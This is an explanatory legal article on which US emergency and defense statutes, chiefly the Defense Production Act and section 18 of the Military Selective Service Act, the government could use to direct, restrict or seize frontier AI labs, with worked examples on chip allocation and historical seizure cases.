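# Emergency Laws the US Government Could Use to Control AI Companies

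## What legal power does a president have over a private company?

A US president has no general power to command a private company. The authority for an order must come from the Constitution or a statute, and a company can challenge that authority in court. Over the past century, Congress has passed many statutes that grant it in wars, foreign crises, shortages and breakdowns. People call them emergency laws, though several apply without a declared emergency.

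Congress wrote most of these laws long before anyone trained a large AI model. They matter to AI now because a few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose models. These include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An administration that wanted to direct, restrict or take over a frontier lab without new legislation would have to rely on these older laws. How far it could go depends first on a constitutional question, and the leading case on that question is the 1952 steel seizure case, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

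### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers of America could not agree on a new contract. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, but the board's report did not resolve it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly all their weapons contained steel. On April 8, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

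The takeover was limited. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government, and the companies could keep paying dividends and interest. But the order also gave the Secretary control over the terms of employment, the subject of the dispute.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, it held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the seizure was unlawful. The vote was 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom, a civics-education site.

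Justice Tom Clark, who voted against the seizure, counted three statutes that Truman could have used. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president take immediate possession of a plant whose owner refused or failed to fill a defense order on time. The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, let him ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days and then required him to report to Congress. The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 to steer industry toward military needs, provided for mediation, which Truman had tried. It also allowed the government to condemn property through the courts, but Truman had not used that procedure, and the government's lawyers dismissed it as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had also voted down a power to seize strike-bound plants when it debated Taft-Hartley.

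Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court held that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not rely on a statute, and Black found no authority in the Constitution. The president's power as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. His duty to execute the laws did not justify the seizure either, because Truman's order carried out his own policy rather than one set by Congress. Black also rejected the argument that the companies should accept the seizure and sue for money afterwards, because it was doubtful that they could recover anything for an unlawful taking and the damage to an operating business would be hard to measure.

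Some of the justices in the majority would not have gone as far as Black. Clark thought the Constitution gives the president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency" where Congress has set no procedure for the crisis. Justice Harold Burton left undecided what a president could do in the face of an imminent invasion or threatened attack. A president who acted against an AI company without a statute would have to rely on these opinions and show both that the danger was that grave and that Congress had set no procedure for dealing with it.

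The three dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, argued that a president who kept the mills open was executing the laws, because Congress had voted $130 billion for defense and military aid since the attack in Korea and the programs this money paid for needed steel. A president could make the same argument about compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models), though it lost in 1952.

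Later courts have leaned most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by how they stand to the will of Congress:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its maximum. A seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions," and the burden of persuasion would fall on whoever attacked it.
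2. Congress has neither granted the authority nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already legislated on when and how the government may take industrial property, and Truman had bypassed those laws. This is why government lawyers look for a statute first. An order to a frontier lab that fits the terms of the DPA starts with a presumption that it is lawful, but the same order issued on the president's authority alone, in a field where Congress has set conditions, would fall in the third category, as Truman's did.

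### How a national emergency works

Jackson did not think this left the country defenseless, because Congress could grant standby powers that take effect only in a war or a proclaimed emergency. Congress had often done so. In 1973 a Senate committee listed some 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019). Most were standby powers, and until the 1970s a single proclamation could activate all of them. Congress curtailed this practice with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (50 U.S.C. §§ 1601–1651).

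*Statutory Legislative Procedures*, part of the House of Representatives' rules manual, sets out the main provisions of the National Emergencies Act. The president declares a national emergency, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The declaration only activates powers that Congress has granted in other statutes, and the president must specify which of them he means to use. He largely decides what counts as an emergency, since the law sets no limit beyond the word itself, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

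An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, notifies Congress and publishes a notice that it will continue. Presidents routinely renew emergencies, and Jackson had foreseen something similar when he wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that an emergency declared over the Iranian hostage crisis is still in effect after more than four decades.

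The president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by joint resolution. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Once a member introduces a resolution, the committee has 15 calendar days to report it and the chamber has three more to vote, unless the chamber decides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* notes that the Act gives no guidance on how to count these deadlines. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers. When an emergency ends, the powers end too, but penalties already incurred and proceedings already under way are unaffected.

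The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 law on dealings that involve foreign interests. Of the laws an administration could use against a frontier AI lab, it is the only one that clearly requires the president to declare a national emergency. The president must also identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

The government does not need to declare an emergency to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), seize a plant that fails to fill a defense order, impose export controls, issue secrecy orders on patent applications, use patented inventions, exercise its emergency power over electricity supply, or have the Defense Department exclude a risky supplier. Most of these powers require a finding by the president or an official, and declaring an emergency at most makes an order last longer or loosens a condition.

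The wartime section of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a presidential proclamation, but for radio facilities, the president can proclaim a "national emergency" short of war. The Justice Department concluded in *Applicability of the National Emergencies Act* (2016) that the 1976 Act covers any statute whose powers apply "during a national emergency," even if the statute does not expressly require a declaration, unless Congress has exempted it. On that reading, a president who relied on a national emergency short of war would also have to follow the 1976 Act's procedure.

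The main powers of the DPA don't require an emergency declaration, but they expire on a set date, called a sunset, unless Congress extends them. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft (2026) of a stopgap funding bill moved the sunset from September 30 to December 11, 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a summary from a contractors' trade group, lists the DPA among the laws the bill extends, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. Without another extension, the powers to put defense orders first, allocate resources and demand industrial information will lapse on December 11.

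### What control of a frontier lab could mean

Truman only wanted the steel companies to keep making steel. A government might want several different things from a frontier lab, and a law that helps it get one of them may be no use for another.

- It might only want information: what the lab is training, how much compute the work takes, how the safety tests came out.
- It might want to buy priority access, so that the lab serves a defense customer first and other customers wait.
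- It might want a changed model, for example one that no longer refuses certain military tasks. Here the lab would have to make something that it does not already sell.
- It might want to stop a release, at home, abroad or both.
- It might want secrecy, so that the lab and its researchers may not disclose a method or a result.
- It might want to hold the model weights or the data centers. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model, and whoever has a copy and enough computers can run it. A government could therefore take a copy and leave the lab with its own. To deprive the lab of the model, it would have to remove or lock every copy.
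- It might want to direct the staff, by telling researchers what to work on or by keeping them from leaving.

The last of these least resembles anything in the steel case. Truman's order left the mills' managers in place and preserved the workers' right to bargain collectively. Steelmaking was also an established process. If an AI lab's researchers walked out, its existing models would still work, but the next one might never be built.

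The emergency statutes mostly use general terms for what the government may control, such as "materials, services, and facilities" in the DPA or "property" in IEEPA. The government would have to argue that these terms cover a model's weights or a retrained model. The more power it claims, the more likely a court is to ask whether Congress meant to grant it.

The major questions doctrine requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Vague or ambiguous wording is not enough, even if the government's reading of it is plausible.

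The Supreme Court did not use the term "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion until 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine*, and the justices still disagree about when the doctrine applies. Lim (2026), in *What Makes a Question "Major"?*, identifies it as a key point of disagreement in the tariff case. Six justices agreed that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Roberts invoked the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Roberts could, however, cite a 2023 student loan decision in which a majority had rejected nearly the same argument for exempting emergency laws. An AI lab challenging an emergency order could therefore raise the doctrine with some confidence, but it could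 not be sure that five justices would accept that argument.

### The main instruments

| Law | Citation | Trigger | Main thing the government can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, priorities and allocations | 50 U.S.C. § 4511 | President finds it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Performance of defense orders ahead of other work; division of materials, services and facilities among uses |
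| DPA, industrial information | 50 U.S.C. § 4555 | Government needs the information to administer or enforce the DPA | Reports, records and testimony |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | Company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory defense order | Surrender of the plant to the government |
| IEEPA | 50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1702 | Declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | A block or limits on dealings in property with a foreign interest |
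| Export Control Reform Act | 50 U.S.C. §§ 4801–4852 | Controls on national-security or foreign-policy grounds | A license before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national in the United States |
| Invention Secrecy Act | 35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188 | Agency head believes that disclosure of an invention in a patent application would harm national security | Secrecy, with no patent in the meantime |
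| Government use of patents and copyrights | 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Use by or for the United States | No order: the government uses the work, and the owner can sue for compensation |
| Communications Act, section 706 | 47 U.S.C. § 606 | Proclamation of war or threat of war; for radio, also public peril, disaster or other national emergency | Closure or government use of communications facilities |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | 16 U.S.C. § 824a(c) | War, or an Energy Department finding of an electricity emergency | Temporary connection of facilities; generation and delivery of power |
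| Supply-chain risk designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Defense Department finding that a supplier poses a security risk | Exclusion of the supplier from certain defense contracts |

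## What can the Defense Production Act make an AI company do?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government require a frontier lab to fill government orders first, and it may let the government decide how the lab divides its chips among uses. It no longer lets the government requisition property. The 1950 version did, and it also included powers over wages, prices, credit and labor disputes. Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that Congress let all of these powers lapse after the Korean War.

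Three titles of the Act remain in force. Title I, on priorities and allocations, is the one that lets the government make a lab do work it has not agreed to do. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including a power to demand information.

### The two powers in section 101

The central provision of Title I is section 101 (50 U.S.C. § 4511). The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require that contracts or orders he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. He can require anyone he finds capable of performing such an order to accept it. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities among different uses, on whatever terms he thinks national defense calls for.

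The Act uses phrases such as "he deems" and "he finds," which leave courts little room to question the President's judgment that an order helps national defense. A lab would have a stronger case arguing that the statute doesn't cover what the government ordered, or that the government skipped a required step.

The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to keep a researcher at a lab or move one to another employer. The allocation provision covers "services" and does not contain that exclusion. A government lawyer could argue that it therefore lets the government assign workers, but an order that made people work against their will would run into the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. The government could more easily place an order with the lab that only its best engineers can fill, and leave the lab to assign them.

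Section 101(b) bars the president from controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship." Congress gave this restriction its present force in 1953, when it was winding down the wartime economy and wanted to keep these powers for defense production.

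The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling a material's general distribution. That would probably include an order dividing the country's supply of AI chips, but not normally an order to one lab for a share of its capacity.

Section 101(b) has another gap. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991 but left 101(b) referring only to "any material." The government could therefore argue that it may control the general market for a service, such as rented computing or access to a model, without making the findings that 101(b) requires. A court might not accept that argument, because it would oddly give the market for chips more protection than the market for using them.

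### Do chips, models and weights count?

Compute fits the Act's definitions best. "Materials" include components and products, which covers chips. "Facilities" include all types of buildings and structures, and services relating to their use, according to the U.S. Code. That covers a data center and very likely the business of renting it out.

Access to a model fits the Act nearly as well. The definition of "services" in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) covers any effort "needed for or incidental to" the development, production or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. The Act lets the president designate a technology as critical. Access could qualify even without that designation, because the definition also covers efforts for "other national defense programs and activities." If the Pentagon ordered a year's use of a model that a lab already sells to businesses, the lab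 would struggle to argue that this is not a service.

The government would have a harder time using the Act to obtain model weights. It could call a copy of the weights a "product," or rely on the part of the "materials" definition that covers technical information. But that part covers only information "ancillary to the use of" some other material, and weights are valuable in themselves rather than as an accessory to something else. The regulations also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and most frontier labs sell the use of their best models but keep the weights. A lab that already installs its model on a customer's own machines would have a weaker case for refusing.

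The purpose must also be "national defense," which the Act defines broadly. Levin's testimony quotes the definition, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity." Agencies have used the Act well outside the military. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months for work such as housing and power restoration. In 2022, the Biden administration used Title I to deal with a shortage of infant formula.

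A model for military planning clearly qualifies under the Act, and one that finds security flaws in power grid software probably does too. The Act does not list the general goal of keeping American AI ahead of China's, so the government would have to tie that goal to a defense program.

### How a rated order works

A rated order is one that carries a government priority rating. Most are routine. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, according to a government audit cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone. The Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulation (15 CFR part 700) sets the procedure for most rated orders.

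**Who can issue rated orders.** In Executive Order 13603 of 2012, President Obama divided the Title I power among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Energy went to the Secretary of Energy and water to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Commerce received everything not assigned to another secretary, including chips, software and computing services. Commerce lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies place rated orders themselves.

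An official must first determine in writing that the program behind the order is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs. A lab would then most likely receive the order from a Pentagon contracting officer, or from a defense contractor that needs the lab's model to fill a rated order it already holds.

A rated order carries one of two ratings, DO or DX, as *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules explains. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated work. All DO orders have equal priority. In the Defense Department, only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve a DX rating for a program. Each rated order must include the rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement telling the supplier that the regulation applies.

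The lab has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the government can shorten the deadline to as little as six hours. If the lab rejects an order, it must give reasons.

**When the lab must refuse.** A supplier must refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet or that would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher rank it has already accepted. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not refuse a date because of a conflict with unrated work.

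**When the lab may refuse.** The regulation allows a supplier to reject a rated order on these grounds:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item that the supplier does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item or provides the service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or share that it sold in that time.
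- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the DPA or related laws.

A lab may not be able to rely on these grounds for rejecting an order. They come from the regulation, not the statute, which requires only that the president find the company capable of performing. The regulation also lets Commerce direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

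In the best-known case of a company making a product outside its usual business under the Act, General Motors received a $489.4 million Title I contract in April 2020 to build 30,000 ventilators. But General Motors had already begun preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so the case did not test how far the government can push an unwilling company into a new line of work. A separate dispute, which became public in 2026, concerns whether the government could make an AI lab retrain a model or drop its terms of use.

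Once a lab accepts a rated order, it must schedule its work to meet the delivery date, diverting capacity from unrated orders if necessary. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, and they must pass it on to theirs. If the lab rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them might have to displace other customers. The lab may not use the rating to buy more than the order requires.

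Willfully violating Title I of the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier lab, but the possibility of prison might deter executives from disobeying. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Under section 707 of the Act, an AI company would not be liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order," even if a court later found the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that the Act protected the manufacturer even where the government had asked informally for its orders to take priority. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the makers of Agent Orange, the Supreme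 Court held that section 707 gives a company a defense against claims but does not require the government to reimburse it.

Section 707 also forbids suppliers from charging higher prices or imposing different terms for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones. Another section of the Act bars the government from using the DPA to impose price controls unless Congress first authorizes them.

### An illustrative order for half of a lab's chips

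Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips. It has committed 60,000 to customers and uses the other 40,000 to train its next model and run experiments. The Pentagon sends it a DO-rated order for the same hosted service its customers buy, with capacity equal to 50,000 chips, starting in a month. The lab has no other rated orders.

The lab cannot refuse on the ground that it has promised 60,000 chips to others, because those contracts are unrated. It also cannot refuse on the ground that the remaining chips are for its own use, because it has been selling capacity equal to 60,000 chips and the order is for fewer. If the order were for 70,000, the lab could argue that it need not supply the last 10,000. It would also have a good argument if the Pentagon wanted bare chips to run its own software and the lab had only ever sold access to its models, because providing bare chips is a service the lab does not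 perform.

So the lab accepts. It has now committed 110,000 chips, not counting any it needs for training, but has only 100,000. The regulation requires it to make room for the rated order but does not specify whose work to cut. The table shows three ways to make room.

| Use of the chips | Before the order | Lab's own work gives way first | Customers give way first | Everyone is cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
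| Rated order | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Existing customers | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Lab's own training and research | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

If the lab cuts its own work first, customers lose a sixth of their capacity and work on the next model stops. The lab's revenue would rise, since it would be selling the use of all its chips instead of 60,000, and the Pentagon has to meet the lab's regular terms. But delaying the next model might cost the lab far more than it gains, and the DPA provides no compensation for that loss.

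If the lab takes chips from customers first, they lose five-sixths of what they paid for and the lab keeps training on schedule. It is then uncertain whether section 707 protects the lab from liability for all of that loss. The order made the loss of 10,000 chips' worth of service unavoidable, but customers lost another 40,000 chips' worth because the lab put its own training first. They would argue that this further loss resulted from the lab's choice and not from compliance with the order, and a court might agree. The words "directly or indirectly" in section 707 help the lab, but a careful general counsel would not want to rely on them for five-sixths of the company's contracts.

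Even a lab that cut service as little as possible would face some legal risk. The Act protects it only from damages and penalties, so customers could probably still recover prepayments for service they never received. A foreign customer might also sue in a foreign court, which would not have to apply an American statute.

The result would differ if the 60,000 chips were already serving DO orders. A new DO order could then use only the other 40,000, so the lab would have to reject the requested date for the full amount and offer a later one. A DX order, however, could displace the earlier DO work.

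### How an allocation order would differ

A rated order needs a buyer and something to buy. An allocation order needs neither, and the government could use one to control work that the lab does only for itself. The Commerce regulation provides for three types, which in the same example might work like this:

- **A set-aside** would make the lab reserve 50,000 chips for rated orders that have not yet arrived.
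- **An allotment** would set the maximum amount for a particular use, for example no more than 20,000 chips for training new models.
- **A directive** would tell the lab to do something or stop doing it, such as ending a training run and moving the chips to defense work.

The lab would have to comply with any of these allocation orders. It could not refuse on the grounds that let a company reject a rated order, and if it could not comply fully, it would have to tell Commerce why. An allocation order also does not create a sale. Under the allotment, the lab would have to find another use for 20,000 of its 40,000 training chips or leave them idle, and it could recover its loss only if a court found that the government had taken its property.

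On paper, allocation is the stronger power for a government that wants to slow or redirect AI development, but it comes with more conditions. Commerce's policy is to use allocations only when rated orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Commerce must spread the burden fairly and not make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. To control the general distribution of chips, the president would also have to make the findings in section 101(b).

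Agencies have rarely used the power since the Cold War. FEMA used it in April 2020 to bar exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval, when those goods were scarce and hospitals needed them. A cap on training would be easiest to defend in a similar shortage, if the military were short of compute and the labs held most of it. If the government instead imposed a cap to prevent the creation of a dangerous model, it would be using a law about supply to stop a product from being made, and a court would probably require clearer authorization from Congress.

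### Is the Act still in force?

Congress has renewed the Act's expiring powers at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, then authorized the Act retroactively to cover the gap. They lapsed again on September 30, 2025. A funding law enacted on November 12, 2025 revived them until January 30, 2026, and in December 2025 the annual defense policy act extended them to September 30, 2026.

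Section 2004 of the stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, sets the current sunset date of December 11, 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

No further DPA extension appears to have become law. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30. A week later, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) described a Senate plan to combine government funding with the annual defense policy bill and many other measures. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Congress passed the last three DPA extensions as part of government funding bills and defense policy bills, so either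 plan could include another.

Four sections have no expiry date:

- Section 104 limits what the government can do under the Act without further authorization from Congress, and includes the bar on price controls.
- Section 707 is the liability shield.
- Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with government approval and gives them a defense against antitrust claims.
- Section 721 lets the president block certain foreign investments.

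Section 101(c) lets the president prioritize or allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. Under a note in the U.S. Code, this power also survives the Act's expiry unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

If the Act lapses, a lab must still fill the rated orders it already has. The termination clause preserves "the carrying out of" any contract or obligation made before the expiry date, as the law firm Haynes Boone pointed out during the 2025 lapse. Agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing unrated one. But the firm thought they could arguably still place new rated orders under an existing rated contract that fixes terms in advance and lets the agency place orders over time. A lab that holds such a contract with the Pentagon could therefore receive a new rated order during a lapse.

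Enforcement during a lapse is less clear, because the section that makes disobedience a crime is not permanent. If a lab stopped work on an old order after the expiry date, the government could still sue it for breach of contract, but a prosecution would face the objection that the criminal section had expired.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

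The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would restrict the power to control the civilian market, in section 101(b), to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. On that wording, the government would need one of these emergencies to allocate the nation's AI chips, and the allocation could last only a year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that national defense required it. The Pentagon could still send a lab a rated order without one of these emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill suggests that the restriction would apply to all of Title I, which would be a major change for AI companies because the president can now issue rated orders without declaring anything.

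The bill would make a smaller change to the rules for ordinary rated orders. It would strike "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate," so the president would have to deem an order necessary for national defense. This might not stop many orders, since the president would still decide what is necessary. The maximum fine for disobedience would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

Another provision of the bill would let agencies that hold Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. An agency that wanted a lab's weights could try to waive the regulation that lets a company refuse an order for something it does not sell, though the bill's sponsors may have had slow purchasing rules in mind.

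## Can the government seize a company that refuses a defense order?

The government can take over a company's plant if the company refuses certain defense orders, but the DPA does not give it that power. It would have to use section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which dates from 1948, or an industrial mobilization section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Both let the government occupy and run a plant but require it to pay rent. Congress wrote them with physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful that they cover a frontier lab's models.

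The DPA once let the government take property even if the owner had not refused an order. Title II, as Congress passed it in 1950, let the president requisition equipment and supplies, along with the materials or facilities needed to make or run them. He had to find that national defense needed the property immediately and that he could not get it any other way. Under a law like that, the government could take a lab's chips without ordering anything from the lab first. Title II lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to congressional testimony by Nicastro (2024) of the Congressional Research Service. Under section 18 and the Title 10 provision, the government must first place an order, and the company must refuse or fail to fill it.

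### The two laws that remain

Both laws are in force, and neither has an expiration date, so they would remain in effect if the DPA lapsed on December 11. Congress renumbered the Title 10 provision from 10 U.S.C. § 2538 to § 4882, effective January 1, 2022. The table compares the two laws' terms, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* and *Industrial mobilization*.

| Condition | Section 18 (50 U.S.C. § 3816) | Title 10 provision (10 U.S.C. § 4882) |
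|---|---|---|
| Who places the order | President, through the head of any agency | President, through the head of any department |
| War | Not required | War, or imminent war |
| Goods | "Articles or materials" whose procurement Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces | "Necessary products or materials" of a type the company makes or could make |
| What allows a seizure | Refusal or failure to put the order first, fill it on time, or supply the right kind, quality and quantity at a negotiated or later-determined price | Refusal to put the order first, make the supplies ordered, or furnish them at a price the department considers reasonable |
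| What the government may possess | Any plant, mine or other facility of the company | A plant that makes, or could readily be made to make, arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies |
| Criminal penalty | For willful refusal, up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both | Up to three years in prison and a fine |
| Payment | Fair and just compensation for goods; rent for the plant | Fair and just compensation for goods; rent for the plant |

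Section 18 is the more likely choice, because the president can use it in peacetime. In the steel case, Justice Clark listed it among the powers Truman could have used but didn't. President George H. W. Bush's *Executive Order 12742* delegated the power to place orders under both laws. He signed it in January 1991, when the DPA had lapsed and the Gulf War was about to begin. For section 18, the U.S. Code describes a delegation of only the power to place orders, which suggests that the president still decides whether to seize a plant.

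The government must tell the company that it is placing the order under section 18. If a lab refused an ordinary rated order that did not mention section 18, the refusal would be a weak basis for a seizure.

If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the government must also notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers and wait for 60 days of continuous session. Days when either chamber is away for more than three days do not count, and a final adjournment breaks the count. If the government sent notice in early December 2026, the waiting period could not finish before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Section 18 also lets either chamber block the order by resolution, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot give one chamber that kind of veto. A court might have to decide whether the waiting period is still valid without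 the veto.

The government could try to avoid the wait by offering a low price for a copy of a lab's model weights, since a copy costs almost nothing to make. But section 18 requires fair and just compensation, and the lab would argue that a copy of its best model is worth far more than $25 million. Even if the two sides couldn't agree on a price, the lab would have to deliver the copy and accept whatever price it turns out to be entitled to.

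Unlike the DPA regulation, section 18 has no exception for goods that a company does not already supply. It applies to any facility that the president determines "can be readily converted" to making them. An administration that wanted a retrained model could argue that a lab's data centers need no conversion because they already train models. The lab would answer that the hard part is the research, which, unlike retooling a factory, has no guaranteed result.

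### Do these laws cover models and data centers?

Section 18 probably doesn't cover online services. It mentions only articles and materials, and Congress did not add services to it as it did to the DPA. If the Pentagon wanted a year's access to a hosted model, the lab could argue, probably correctly, that this was a service.

Whether model weights count as an article is a closer question. The government would argue that weights on a drive are an article like any other because the lab makes them, the Pentagon can take delivery of them, and they work without the lab's continuing help. The lab would argue that only the drive is an article, since the weights are information. It could cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law means material things and does not include digital files sent electronically. That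 ruling concerned a different statute, and the government might get around it by insisting on a physical drive. Title 10 uses the word "products," which suits a model better, but the president could invoke that provision only when the country was at war or war was imminent.

**Authorized procurement.** Congress must have authorized the procurement "exclusively for the use of the armed forces." The government could point to military AI programs in the annual defense acts and say that it wants this copy of the model only for the armed forces. On a stricter reading, Congress must have authorized the purchase of these particular goods for military use, and a budget line for "artificial intelligence" would not be enough. On either reading, the government could not use section 18 to get a model for a civilian agency such as the Treasury. Section 18 also covers goods for the Atomic Energy Commission,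 which no longer exists. The agencies that inherited its functions might claim that part of the power, perhaps for work on nuclear weapons.

**Plant or facility.** A data center has a good chance of counting as an "other facility" under section 18, because it takes in electricity and data and a training run produces a model. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of such a lab, finds the comparison with steel mills partly apt for this reason. A lab could reply that "other facility" comes after "plant" and "mine" and must mean a place of the same kind. That argument is stronger for a data center that only runs finished models for customers. It is stronger still under Title 10, where the government may seize only a "plant" that is equipped to manufacture or can readily be transformed to do so.

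Ownership may matter more than the definition. Section 18 lets the government take possession of a facility "of such person," meaning the company that received the order. A lab that rents its compute could argue that the building belongs to a cloud company, which hasn't refused an order. The government could then order from the cloud company directly, but computing is also a service.

### The Montgomery Ward seizures

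The court case closest to this kind of dispute involved Montgomery Ward, a retailer that in the early 1940s sold clothes, farm machinery and other goods by mail and through more than 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and refused to obey the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labor disputes. After workers in Chicago went on strike in April 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's Chicago properties.

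Roosevelt relied partly on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943. The act extended the seizure power in the 1940 draft law, a forerunner of section 18, to plants where a strike was holding up the war effort, even if the company had not refused an order. But it still covered only facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of useful articles, and Montgomery Ward was mostly a retailer.

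The government left after less than two weeks. In December 1944, after another strike, the Army seized company properties in several cities, and the government asked a court to confirm its authority to do so. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), the federal district court for northern Illinois held that the government lacked that authority. The judge consulted several dictionaries and found none that defined "production" to include distribution. He also relied on a recent Supreme Court opinion holding that wartime laws restrain citizens only as far as their language "clearly and unmistakably" indicates.

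An appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). The government returned the properties on October 18, 1945, before the Supreme Court could hear the case. In *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S.* (1945), the Supreme Court then set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed, so neither reading became binding precedent.

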